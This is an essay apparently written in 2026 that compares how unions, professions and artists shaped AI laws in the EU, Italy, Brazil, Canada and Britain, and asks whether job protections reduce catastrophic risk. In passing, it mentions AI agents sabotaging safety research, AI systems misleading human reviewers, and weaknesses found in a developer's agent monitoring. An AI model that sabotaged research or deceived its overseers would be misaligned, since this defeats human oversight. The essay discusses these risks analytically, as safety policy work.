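The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. It also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office can now carry out inspections and has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

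### Did labour help or harm the systemic-risk duties?

Creative workers' unions probably helped Parliament a little in resisting self-regulation. They opposed it publicly during the weeks when three large governments were demanding it, and they gave Parliament a reason to reject it that was unrelated to catastrophic risk. But Parliament had already refused to give in, and the unions' effect is hard to separate from that of the researchers who wrote letters the same month. The unions also cared more about disclosure than dangerous capabilities, so a deal with strict copyright rules and no systemic-risk tier might have satisfied them.

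There is no sign that ETUC's gains weakened the systemic-risk duties. The employment rules bind different companies under a different part of the Act, and the November crisis was about models. Negotiators had agreed in principle on the high-risk opt-out in late October, before that crisis began. Parliament might still have given up the duty to consult workers in exchange for the duties on models, since both were open questions in the same secret talks, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

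Putting everything in one law may have helped Parliament secure binding rules on models. France, Germany and Italy said they wanted the rest of the Act, and elections in June 2024 left little time to start again, so Parliament could threaten to let the whole law fail unless it included those rules. The three governments could have blocked a separate bill on models.

The combined law gave thousands of employers and manufacturers a reason to want a delay. Adding job clauses to an American safety bill carries the same danger. The EU's delay applied to the employment rules but not to the duties on models. This was partly lucky timing, because the duties on models were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

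## National AI laws in Italy, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom

The four countries have handled the demands of workers, professions and creators differently. Italy gave its professions their own article in a national AI law. Brazil's Senate followed the EU and put copyright, work and powerful models in one bill. Canada's government added duties on general-purpose models to a bill that then lapsed. The British government promised a bill covering only the most powerful models, and repeatedly delayed it.

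### Italy's rule for the professions

Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 covers the "intellectual professions", which include law, accountancy and architecture. It limits AI in these professions to instrumental and supporting tasks and requires human intellectual work to predominate (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Professionals must also tell clients in plain language about the AI systems they use. Other articles leave medical decisions to doctors and legal judgements to magistrates.

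The law has no test for which kind of work prevails. If an AI system drafts a forty-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends two hours correcting it, the lawyer did nearly all the work measured in hours but very little measured in pages. Article 13 also sets no penalty of its own and doesn't stop a company from offering legal advice directly to the public through a chatbot, so it protects professionals less than the Illinois therapy ban does.

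The government included the rule in its bill in May 2024. That month two lawyers, La Lumia and Vaciago (2024), sent the Chamber of Deputies a submission welcoming the bill's guarantees for the professions and the courts. Gaetano Stella, president of the professionals' confederation Confprofessioni, was also pleased that the bill paid attention to the professions, which he thought AI might hit especially hard (Stella, 2024, *Audizione del Presidente di Confprofessioni, dott. Gaetano Stella*). Both statements came after the government had written the rule, so they are evidence that professionals liked it but not that they asked for it, though they may well have done so in private.

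Professional bodies had other reasons to like the law. It directs the government to provide for AI training run by the professional orders, which license practitioners, and to allow for "fair compensation" that varies with the responsibilities and risks of using AI. An accountant might be able to charge more for taking responsibility for work done by AI. MediaLaws' *Trust at the core* defends Article 13 as a way to strengthen trust between professionals and clients. That is a good argument for telling clients about AI but a weaker one for limiting its use, since informed clients could decide whether to accept more of it.

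The Senate softened the rule slightly. The legal analysis *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025) explains that the original bill "permitted" AI only for supporting tasks, while the amended one says its use is "aimed" only at them. Agrati links the change to EU law, because the original bill restricted AI in the professions whether or not a system was high-risk under the AI Act. *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (Burelli, 2025) reports that the European Commission sent Italy a formal opinion on the bill in November 2024, but that it concerned other articles, on data centres and the labelling of AI content. There is no sign that technology companies secured the change.

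Italy's AI law gives employees less protection than professionals. It requires employers to inform workers about AI in the cases that an existing decree covers, and it creates an observatory at the labour ministry to study AI's effects on jobs. The Democratic Party, the main opposition, voted against the bill, which the Chamber passed by 136 to 94 with five abstentions. The party complained that the bill lacked protection for work (Deputati PD's *DDL sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025)).

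### Does the Italian law address frontier risk?

Italy's Law 132 creates no safety duties for frontier developers, and Article 3 rules out any new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the EU's AI Act. The provisions on professions didn't displace any such duties, because the EU already regulates frontier developers and Italy would have had little room to add its own rules even without those provisions.

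Article 24 is the closest the law comes to a safety provision. It lets the government create new crimes for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, releasing or professionally using AI, if the failure causes a concrete danger to life, public safety or the security of the state. The clause covers ordinary accidents as well as catastrophes, so these crimes might apply to a hospital that used a faulty diagnostic tool as well as to a developer who released a dangerous model without safeguards.

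The value of Italy's AI law depends on the decrees that implement it. In June 2026, the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two of them (Sky TG24, *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi*, 2026). They cover the powers of the national authorities, training, police use of AI, and civil and criminal liability (Briotti, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). By August the cabinet had approved implementing decrees, and the criminal penalties worried large technology companies, according to a short summary of a magazine article (Zazoom, *Sull’AI l’Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech*, 2026). Their worry suggests that the penalties could matter to them, but not that the penalties would prevent a catastrophe.

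Unions did not visibly campaign for these penalties. CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, objected in its *Disegno di Legge 1146* (2024) to giving the government such broad powers to legislate by decree. Its objection was reasonable on democratic grounds, but the criminal clause depends on that kind of power.

Creators also made gains unrelated to safety. The law confirms that copyright protects works made with AI's help only if they result from the author's own intellectual work. It also makes it an offence to extract text or data from online works, including with AI, in ways that Italy's existing copyright exceptions don't allow.

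### Brazil: artists gained more than workers

Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 is much closer to the EU's AI Act. It would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and require developers of general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk to test them and reduce foreseeable risks before release. The bill's definition of systemic risk is based mainly on effects on fundamental rights, which makes it broader and vaguer than California's definition of catastrophic risk.

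Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024 after a campaign by artists, including the singer Marisa Monte, who lobbied senators in person. The bill would require developers to disclose the protected works they used in training, let rights holders refuse that use, and require payment for commercial uses. These protections go considerably further than those European creators got from the EU's AI Act.

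Earlier drafts of Brazil's AI bill included human supervision of automated decisions to punish or dismiss workers, and language against replacing workers on a large scale without collective bargaining. Industry federations, led by the National Confederation of Industry, opposed such rules. The Senate's text mostly tells regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines for reducing harm to workers, training them and encouraging collective agreements. It would give employers no firm duty to keep anyone in a job.

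Senators weakened the job rules but kept the duties on powerful models and the copyright rules. The Senate passed the bill by a voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted, and it is impossible to tell whether the artists' campaign won votes that the model duties needed.

The bill has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies ever since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, was still writing his report. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). This was sensible because the Senate would have the final say on any changes the Chamber made.

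The following month, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 related proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) blames a group of deputies aligned with technology companies. He writes that the companies want to delay the bill as long as possible. If they can't stop it, they want to remove its substance and leave risk classification and copyright to later regulation. Copyright gives the companies another reason to resist, because paying for training data could cost much more than testing a model.

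The artists were not the only cause of the delay. Leitão describes the same deputies repeatedly delaying a competition bill that has nothing to do with copyright. Brazil's technology companies and their allies would probably also have resisted a bill limited to risk duties, though perhaps less strongly.

### Canada's bill ran out of time

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also included a new privacy law. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but left the government to define "high-impact" later. The responsible minister could have ordered a company to stop using or offering such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm, a stronger power than any in California's SB 53.

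In November 2023, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to fill some of the gaps. The amendments listed hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal among the high-impact uses of AI, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems, including testing and incident reports. With these changes, one bill would have covered both employment software and powerful models, as in the EU.

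Unions, creators and companies told the House of Commons industry committee that they wanted different things from it:

- The Canadian Labour Congress, the largest union federation, complained that the government had not properly consulted workers. It wanted a stronger law with a bigger role for unions.
- Performers', writers' and directors' organisations wanted consent, payment and disclosure when companies used creative work or a performer's likeness in AI.
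- Technology companies wanted narrower definitions and rules that matched those of other countries. Meta and Google objected to including systems that moderate or rank online content.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, took a position closer to that of frontier-safety groups. He urged the committee to act quickly because AI could soon become much more dangerous. He and the labour side both wanted regulation but had different priorities. Bengio preferred an imperfect law soon, while many civil-society critics of AIDA wanted the government to withdraw it and consult the public properly. Starting again could have produced a better law for workers, but it would have left developers without the new duties for years.

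AIDA lapsed in January 2025, but not because of these disagreements. The committee was stuck on the privacy part of Bill C-27 and had not voted on the AI clauses when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. This ended all unfinished government bills. Later that year, Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would not bring AIDA back wholesale.

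If anything crowded out AIDA's safety duties, it was the privacy law in the same bill. Parliament could have considered a separate AI bill on its own schedule, though that bill would still have faced all the complaints about consultation. Because the two were combined, a dispute about a privacy tribunal held up the less controversial parts of AIDA.

### Britain's missing frontier bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that July but did not introduce a bill. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. At the time, companies gave the institute access voluntarily.

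Ministers first delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, later planned a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. The government still hadn't published a bill at the end of 2025.

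The copyright dispute began in December 2024, when the UK government proposed letting companies train AI on protected works unless the owners opted out. Creative industries responded with newspaper campaigns, a protest album of near-silent recordings and a letter from hundreds of artists. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed amending a data bill to make AI companies disclose the works they used. The Lords repeatedly backed her amendments, but the elected House of Commons rejected them each time. The bill became law in June 2025 with only a promise of government reports on the subject.

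Kyle's decision to combine copyright and frontier safety is the best evidence from these countries that a campaign by the creative industries slowed a frontier-safety bill. A law on model testing needs agreement between ministers and a few developers. If it also has to settle copyright, ministers need terms that developers, record labels, publishers and film companies can all accept. However, the creative industries never asked ministers to hold back the safety rules. Ministers had already delayed the narrow bill for other reasons, and could have introduced it while the copyright argument continued.

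The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, published its own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill in April 2024, before the election. The bill would have required employers to assess the risks of AI systems that make or support important decisions about workers, and to consult staff before using them. Workers could have asked for an explanation and a human review. The bill would also have protected them against unfair dismissal by AI and against some uses of emotion recognition.

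The TUC draft placed no duties on frontier developers, and the government didn't adopt it. Neither the draft nor the promised frontier bill reached Parliament, so they didn't compete for time there. Britain's unions worked on a different problem, as California's unions did with the No Robo Bosses Act.

### The four countries side by side

| Country | Rules on powerful models | Gains for workers, professions or creators | Effect on safety provisions | Status |
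|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | No new duties beyond the EU's, but a power to create safety crimes | A limit on AI in the professions and a new copyright offence | None visible | In force; cabinet had approved decrees by August 2026 |
| Brazil | Testing and risk duties | Strong copyright rules and weak job rules | Model duties survived, but copyright gave companies another reason for delay | Stuck in the Chamber in November 2026 |
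| Canada | Proposed duties and a power to stop some systems | Employment software listed as high-impact | None visible; privacy dispute held up the bill | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Promised testing of the most powerful models | No new job or training-disclosure duties | Copyright probably added to the delay | No frontier bill by the end of 2025 |

These cases show that a government can protect professions without regulating frontier models, and that adding creators' demands to a safety bill can create another dispute to settle. Because the cases were chosen for their contrasts, they can't show how often campaigns to protect jobs or creative work help or harm safety laws. Simple comparisons between the countries are also misleading, since Italy already had the EU's rules on models, Canada's parliamentary session ended abruptly, and British ministers worried about the US reaction.

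Brazil may provide a better test. If its deputies remove the copyright rules and then quickly pass the safety duties on powerful models, copyright was probably the main obstacle. If they weaken both, as Leitão expects the companies to demand, opponents will have focused on the artists because they were easier to criticize than the safety duties, which those opponents didn't want either.

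## Whether keeping people in jobs reduces catastrophic risk

A job rule that made a catastrophe less likely would be worth having even if it won no votes for a safety bill. It might do so by slowing the growth of AI companies, by keeping people in positions where they can refuse to do harm, or by keeping governments dependent on their workers. Most job rules passed so far do little of this, because they apply far from where a catastrophe would probably begin.

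### Where a catastrophe could begin

| Starting point | Example | What job rules do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model learns aims its developer didn't intend | Nothing |
| Use inside an AI company | AI agents sabotage safety research | California's SB 947 covers firings and discipline, not research |
| Theft | A criminal gang steals a model's weights | Nothing |
| Misuse | A customer uses a model to design a weapon | Very little, since criminals ignore licensing laws |
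| Critical systems | A faulty AI system runs hospitals or lorries | Human-decision rules can keep a person in charge |

Rules that keep people in jobs do most to reduce catastrophic risk when they cover critical systems. The vetoed truck bills backed by the Teamsters would have required a person in the cab, who could brake if a bad software update reached thousands of trucks at once. California's AB 1979 keeps AI from doing licensed clinical work independently, which could limit the harm if many hospitals bought the same faulty system. But the laws that unions and professions have won so far mostly cover schools, clinics and personnel offices, not power grids or water supplies.

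### AI research inside AI companies

The most worrying gap is the use of AI inside the companies that build it. These companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and improve the next model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much this speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

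*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic, for which METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. An index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

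Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, a model's capabilities depend on both computing power and research methods. If only the methods are improving faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods come from experiments as well as labour, so she uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

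**Rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)**

With computing power fixed, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

These numbers are rough, but a researcher who does ten days' work in a day can't personally check much of what the AI has done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the models involved are also stronger than those the public can use. Companies have their own systems for monitoring AI agents, but Bot Mutiny reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected production.

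A law could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring a named person to approve each large training run, or each extension of what AI agents may do unsupervised. This would be expensive, because waiting for approval would lose some of the speed that makes the agents valuable, and companies would be tempted to make the approval a formality. None of the union-backed bills in California or New York proposed such a rule.

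### How much a job rule could slow AI companies

Job rules could also affect developers indirectly. If hospitals and other employers buy less AI because of them, developers have less revenue to spend on training the next model. The size of this effect depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from sales the rule restricts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and gets 5 per cent of it from health care. A few states that account for a fifth of its health care sales pass a rule that halves sales there. The developer loses $50 billion × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, which is $250 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue.

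That loss is tiny compared with the industry's growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. If a rule removes a share *s* of a developer's revenue and revenue multiplies by *g* each year, it returns to its earlier level after ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*) years.

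| Revenue lost | Delay if revenue grows 8-fold a year | Delay if revenue doubles each year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5% (one sector in a few states) | 21 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10% (a large sector nationwide) | 18 days | 8 weeks |
| 50% (much of the economy) | 4 months | 1 year |

Even these delays could be overestimates. A developer that is short of computing power can sell the capacity hospitals didn't buy to someone else, or use it for its own research. Some of the work can also move. A company that can't automate its call centre in one state can hire a contractor in another, though a hospital can't send its patients abroad so easily.

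A better argument for the slowing effect is that investors pay for future profits. If they value a company on the hope that it will replace most office workers, laws against doing so in several large economies could cut its funding long before they cut its sales. Broad job protection could therefore slow AI much more than the table suggests, but unions have not won protections nearly that broad.

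Slower growth would reduce the risk only if companies or governments used the extra time to make models safer. It could increase the risk if developers kept improving their models internally while the public and legislators saw less of what the models could do.

### The power to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't begin with an accident or an attack. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments also have reason to keep citizens healthy and educated because they depend on their taxes.

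If AI does most of the work, a government can get its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded governments that can ignore their citizens. People might still vote, but officials would depend on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement, and protests would threaten them less. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. Humanity could end up permanently powerless, and possibly extinct, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

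This is the best safety argument for keeping people in jobs, but it applies to some jobs much more than others. A judge or police officer who refuses an order can obstruct a government that abuses its power, whereas a therapist usually can't. The argument therefore supports Italy's AI law, which leaves judgments to magistrates, more than it supports Illinois's ban on AI therapy. California's ban on replacing state university faculty with AI falls in between, since universities train people to question the government but don't enforce its orders.

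A job also gives its holder less power if it exists only because the law forbids replacing them with a cheaper machine. While the ban lasts, a school can't replace striking teachers with AI, so the teachers have leverage. But a government that no longer needs their work or their taxes could repeal the ban. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that people who live on payments from the state depend on it more than it depends on them.

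Kulveit and colleagues doubt that rules requiring human oversight will last, because companies will try harder to get round them as they become more expensive, and countries without them may become the most powerful. They call these rules "stopgaps" but think they might buy time for better solutions. In their simplified economic model of the transition, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that happened, workers might not demand protection until they were about to lose the power to get it, which is a reason to pass rules early.

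In its account of gradual loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a path on which people lose their jobs and can't afford basic necessities. Cash payments could prevent that hardship just as well as jobs could. Jobs have an advantage over cash only if the concern is political power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt the progress. Union campaigns are one way they might do so, so this criticism makes the campaigns look more useful.

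### How well people check machines

Rules that require a person to make the decision reduce risk only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Legislators usually assume that people will. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the standard approach in American rules on government AI.

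Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also do harm, because they give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when a bad algorithm makes a mistake. Green said in an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that reviewers often have many cases and little time.

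*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious.

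Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. All of them could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses for six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors in three of those diagnoses. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment, although they were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice rather than the overall effect of AI on diagnosis.

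Some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies of the bias had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and four others with experts found none. But the mammogram and diagnosis experiments found bias even among experts working on realistic cases, so expertise isn't enough by itself. Accountability may help, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. If so, a nurse who could lose her licence may check more carefully than an anonymous reviewer, which is a modest point in favour of professional licensing.

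Reviewers may become less careful as AI improves. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, tested how people use advice in national-security scenarios. Participants' decisions depended partly on their trust in AI and on how competent the researchers said the adviser was. A reviewer who has watched a system get 10,000 decisions right has good reason to trust the next one, and so could miss a rare but serious error.

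None of these experiments involved an AI system that was trying to mislead its reviewer. Catastrophic risk includes systems that might, and they would presumably make the errors a person was least likely to catch. Against such a system, a hurried manager comparing a score with the system's own data would be almost useless. A reviewer with enough time, independent evidence and the authority to stop the system would have a better chance. Green proposes making agencies show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and giving the public a say in the decision. The requirement to show that oversight works would also suit hospitals and AI companies.

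### Coal mines and train crews

Unions have reduced deaths in at least one dangerous industry. Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide, but even 29 per cent fewer is a large benefit.

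Union mines reported more minor injuries, perhaps because their workers were more willing to report them, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Union mines have fewer serious injuries*, which covers an earlier draft of the study. Morantz therefore gave most weight to deaths and serious injuries, which are harder to hide. Earlier research found no safety benefit from unions in the 1970s and 1980s, so a union doesn't automatically make a mine safer. The magazine lists better union safety programmes and changes in federal scrutiny among the possible reasons for the improvement.

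According to a news report republished by Stanford Law School, the miners' union and its allies credit safety committees and protection for workers who speak up. Neither prevents a mine from replacing miners with machines, so the coal evidence supports giving workers a say over safety much more than it supports preserving their jobs. Miners also have an unusually strong reason to insist on safety because they are the ones who die when a roof collapses, whereas an AI company's employees share the danger of a catastrophe with everyone else.

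The dispute over minimum train crews is closer to the argument about replacement. American rail unions want at least two people on each freight train, while railways argue that automatic braking has made the second person unnecessary. In July 2013, an oil train rolled away after its only operator had parked it for the night, and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A train with three people aboard still derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

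The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 for lack of evidence, and adopted a minimum with exceptions in 2024. Good evidence was hard to get because most American freight trains already had two people, leaving few one-person trains for comparison. A second person can still help after a breakdown or a crash. The unions may be right, but nobody has measured a benefit from crew size comparable to Morantz's estimate for mines.

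AI regulators could have the same difficulty. Nobody learns whether an AI system would have been safer alone if every hospital keeps a nurse in charge. Removing nurses everywhere isn't a good test either, because it may then be too late to find out what they prevented. Supervised trials like Utah's would provide better evidence.

### Workers inside AI companies

The coal evidence is most relevant to AI companies' own staff, who can see problems that the public can't. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress because of AI as a warning threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's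 Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The public learned of the difference because Anthropic gave METR access, but outside evaluators depend on a company's permission. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Employees who already have the information don't need permission to see it, but they do need protection if they report it. Whistleblower law is therefore the labour protection most likely to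 reduce catastrophic risk, and it should cover contractors.

Staff can also act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. That year, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join a union, partly because of the company's military work. A recognised union could bargain for a safety committee, like those in the mines, and for the committee's right to see test results and delay a release.

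Organised staff won't always choose caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The board had a legal duty to put the company's mission before its profits. Many of the employees held shares whose value the crisis threatened, a conflict of interest that coal miners didn't have. A safety committee at an AI company would need members who didn't stand to make millions from the next release.

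American labour law also offers limited protection. It protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but its protection is less certain when they complain about danger to the public. It excludes contractors and supervisors, and a researcher who directs other people's work might count as a supervisor. Safety legislation could protect anyone who refuses to help with work they reasonably believe would cause a catastrophe.

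Such a right is most useful while companies still need their researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. A group of senior researchers could therefore delay a dangerous project by refusing to continue. They may not have this power for long. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI could be doing nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.
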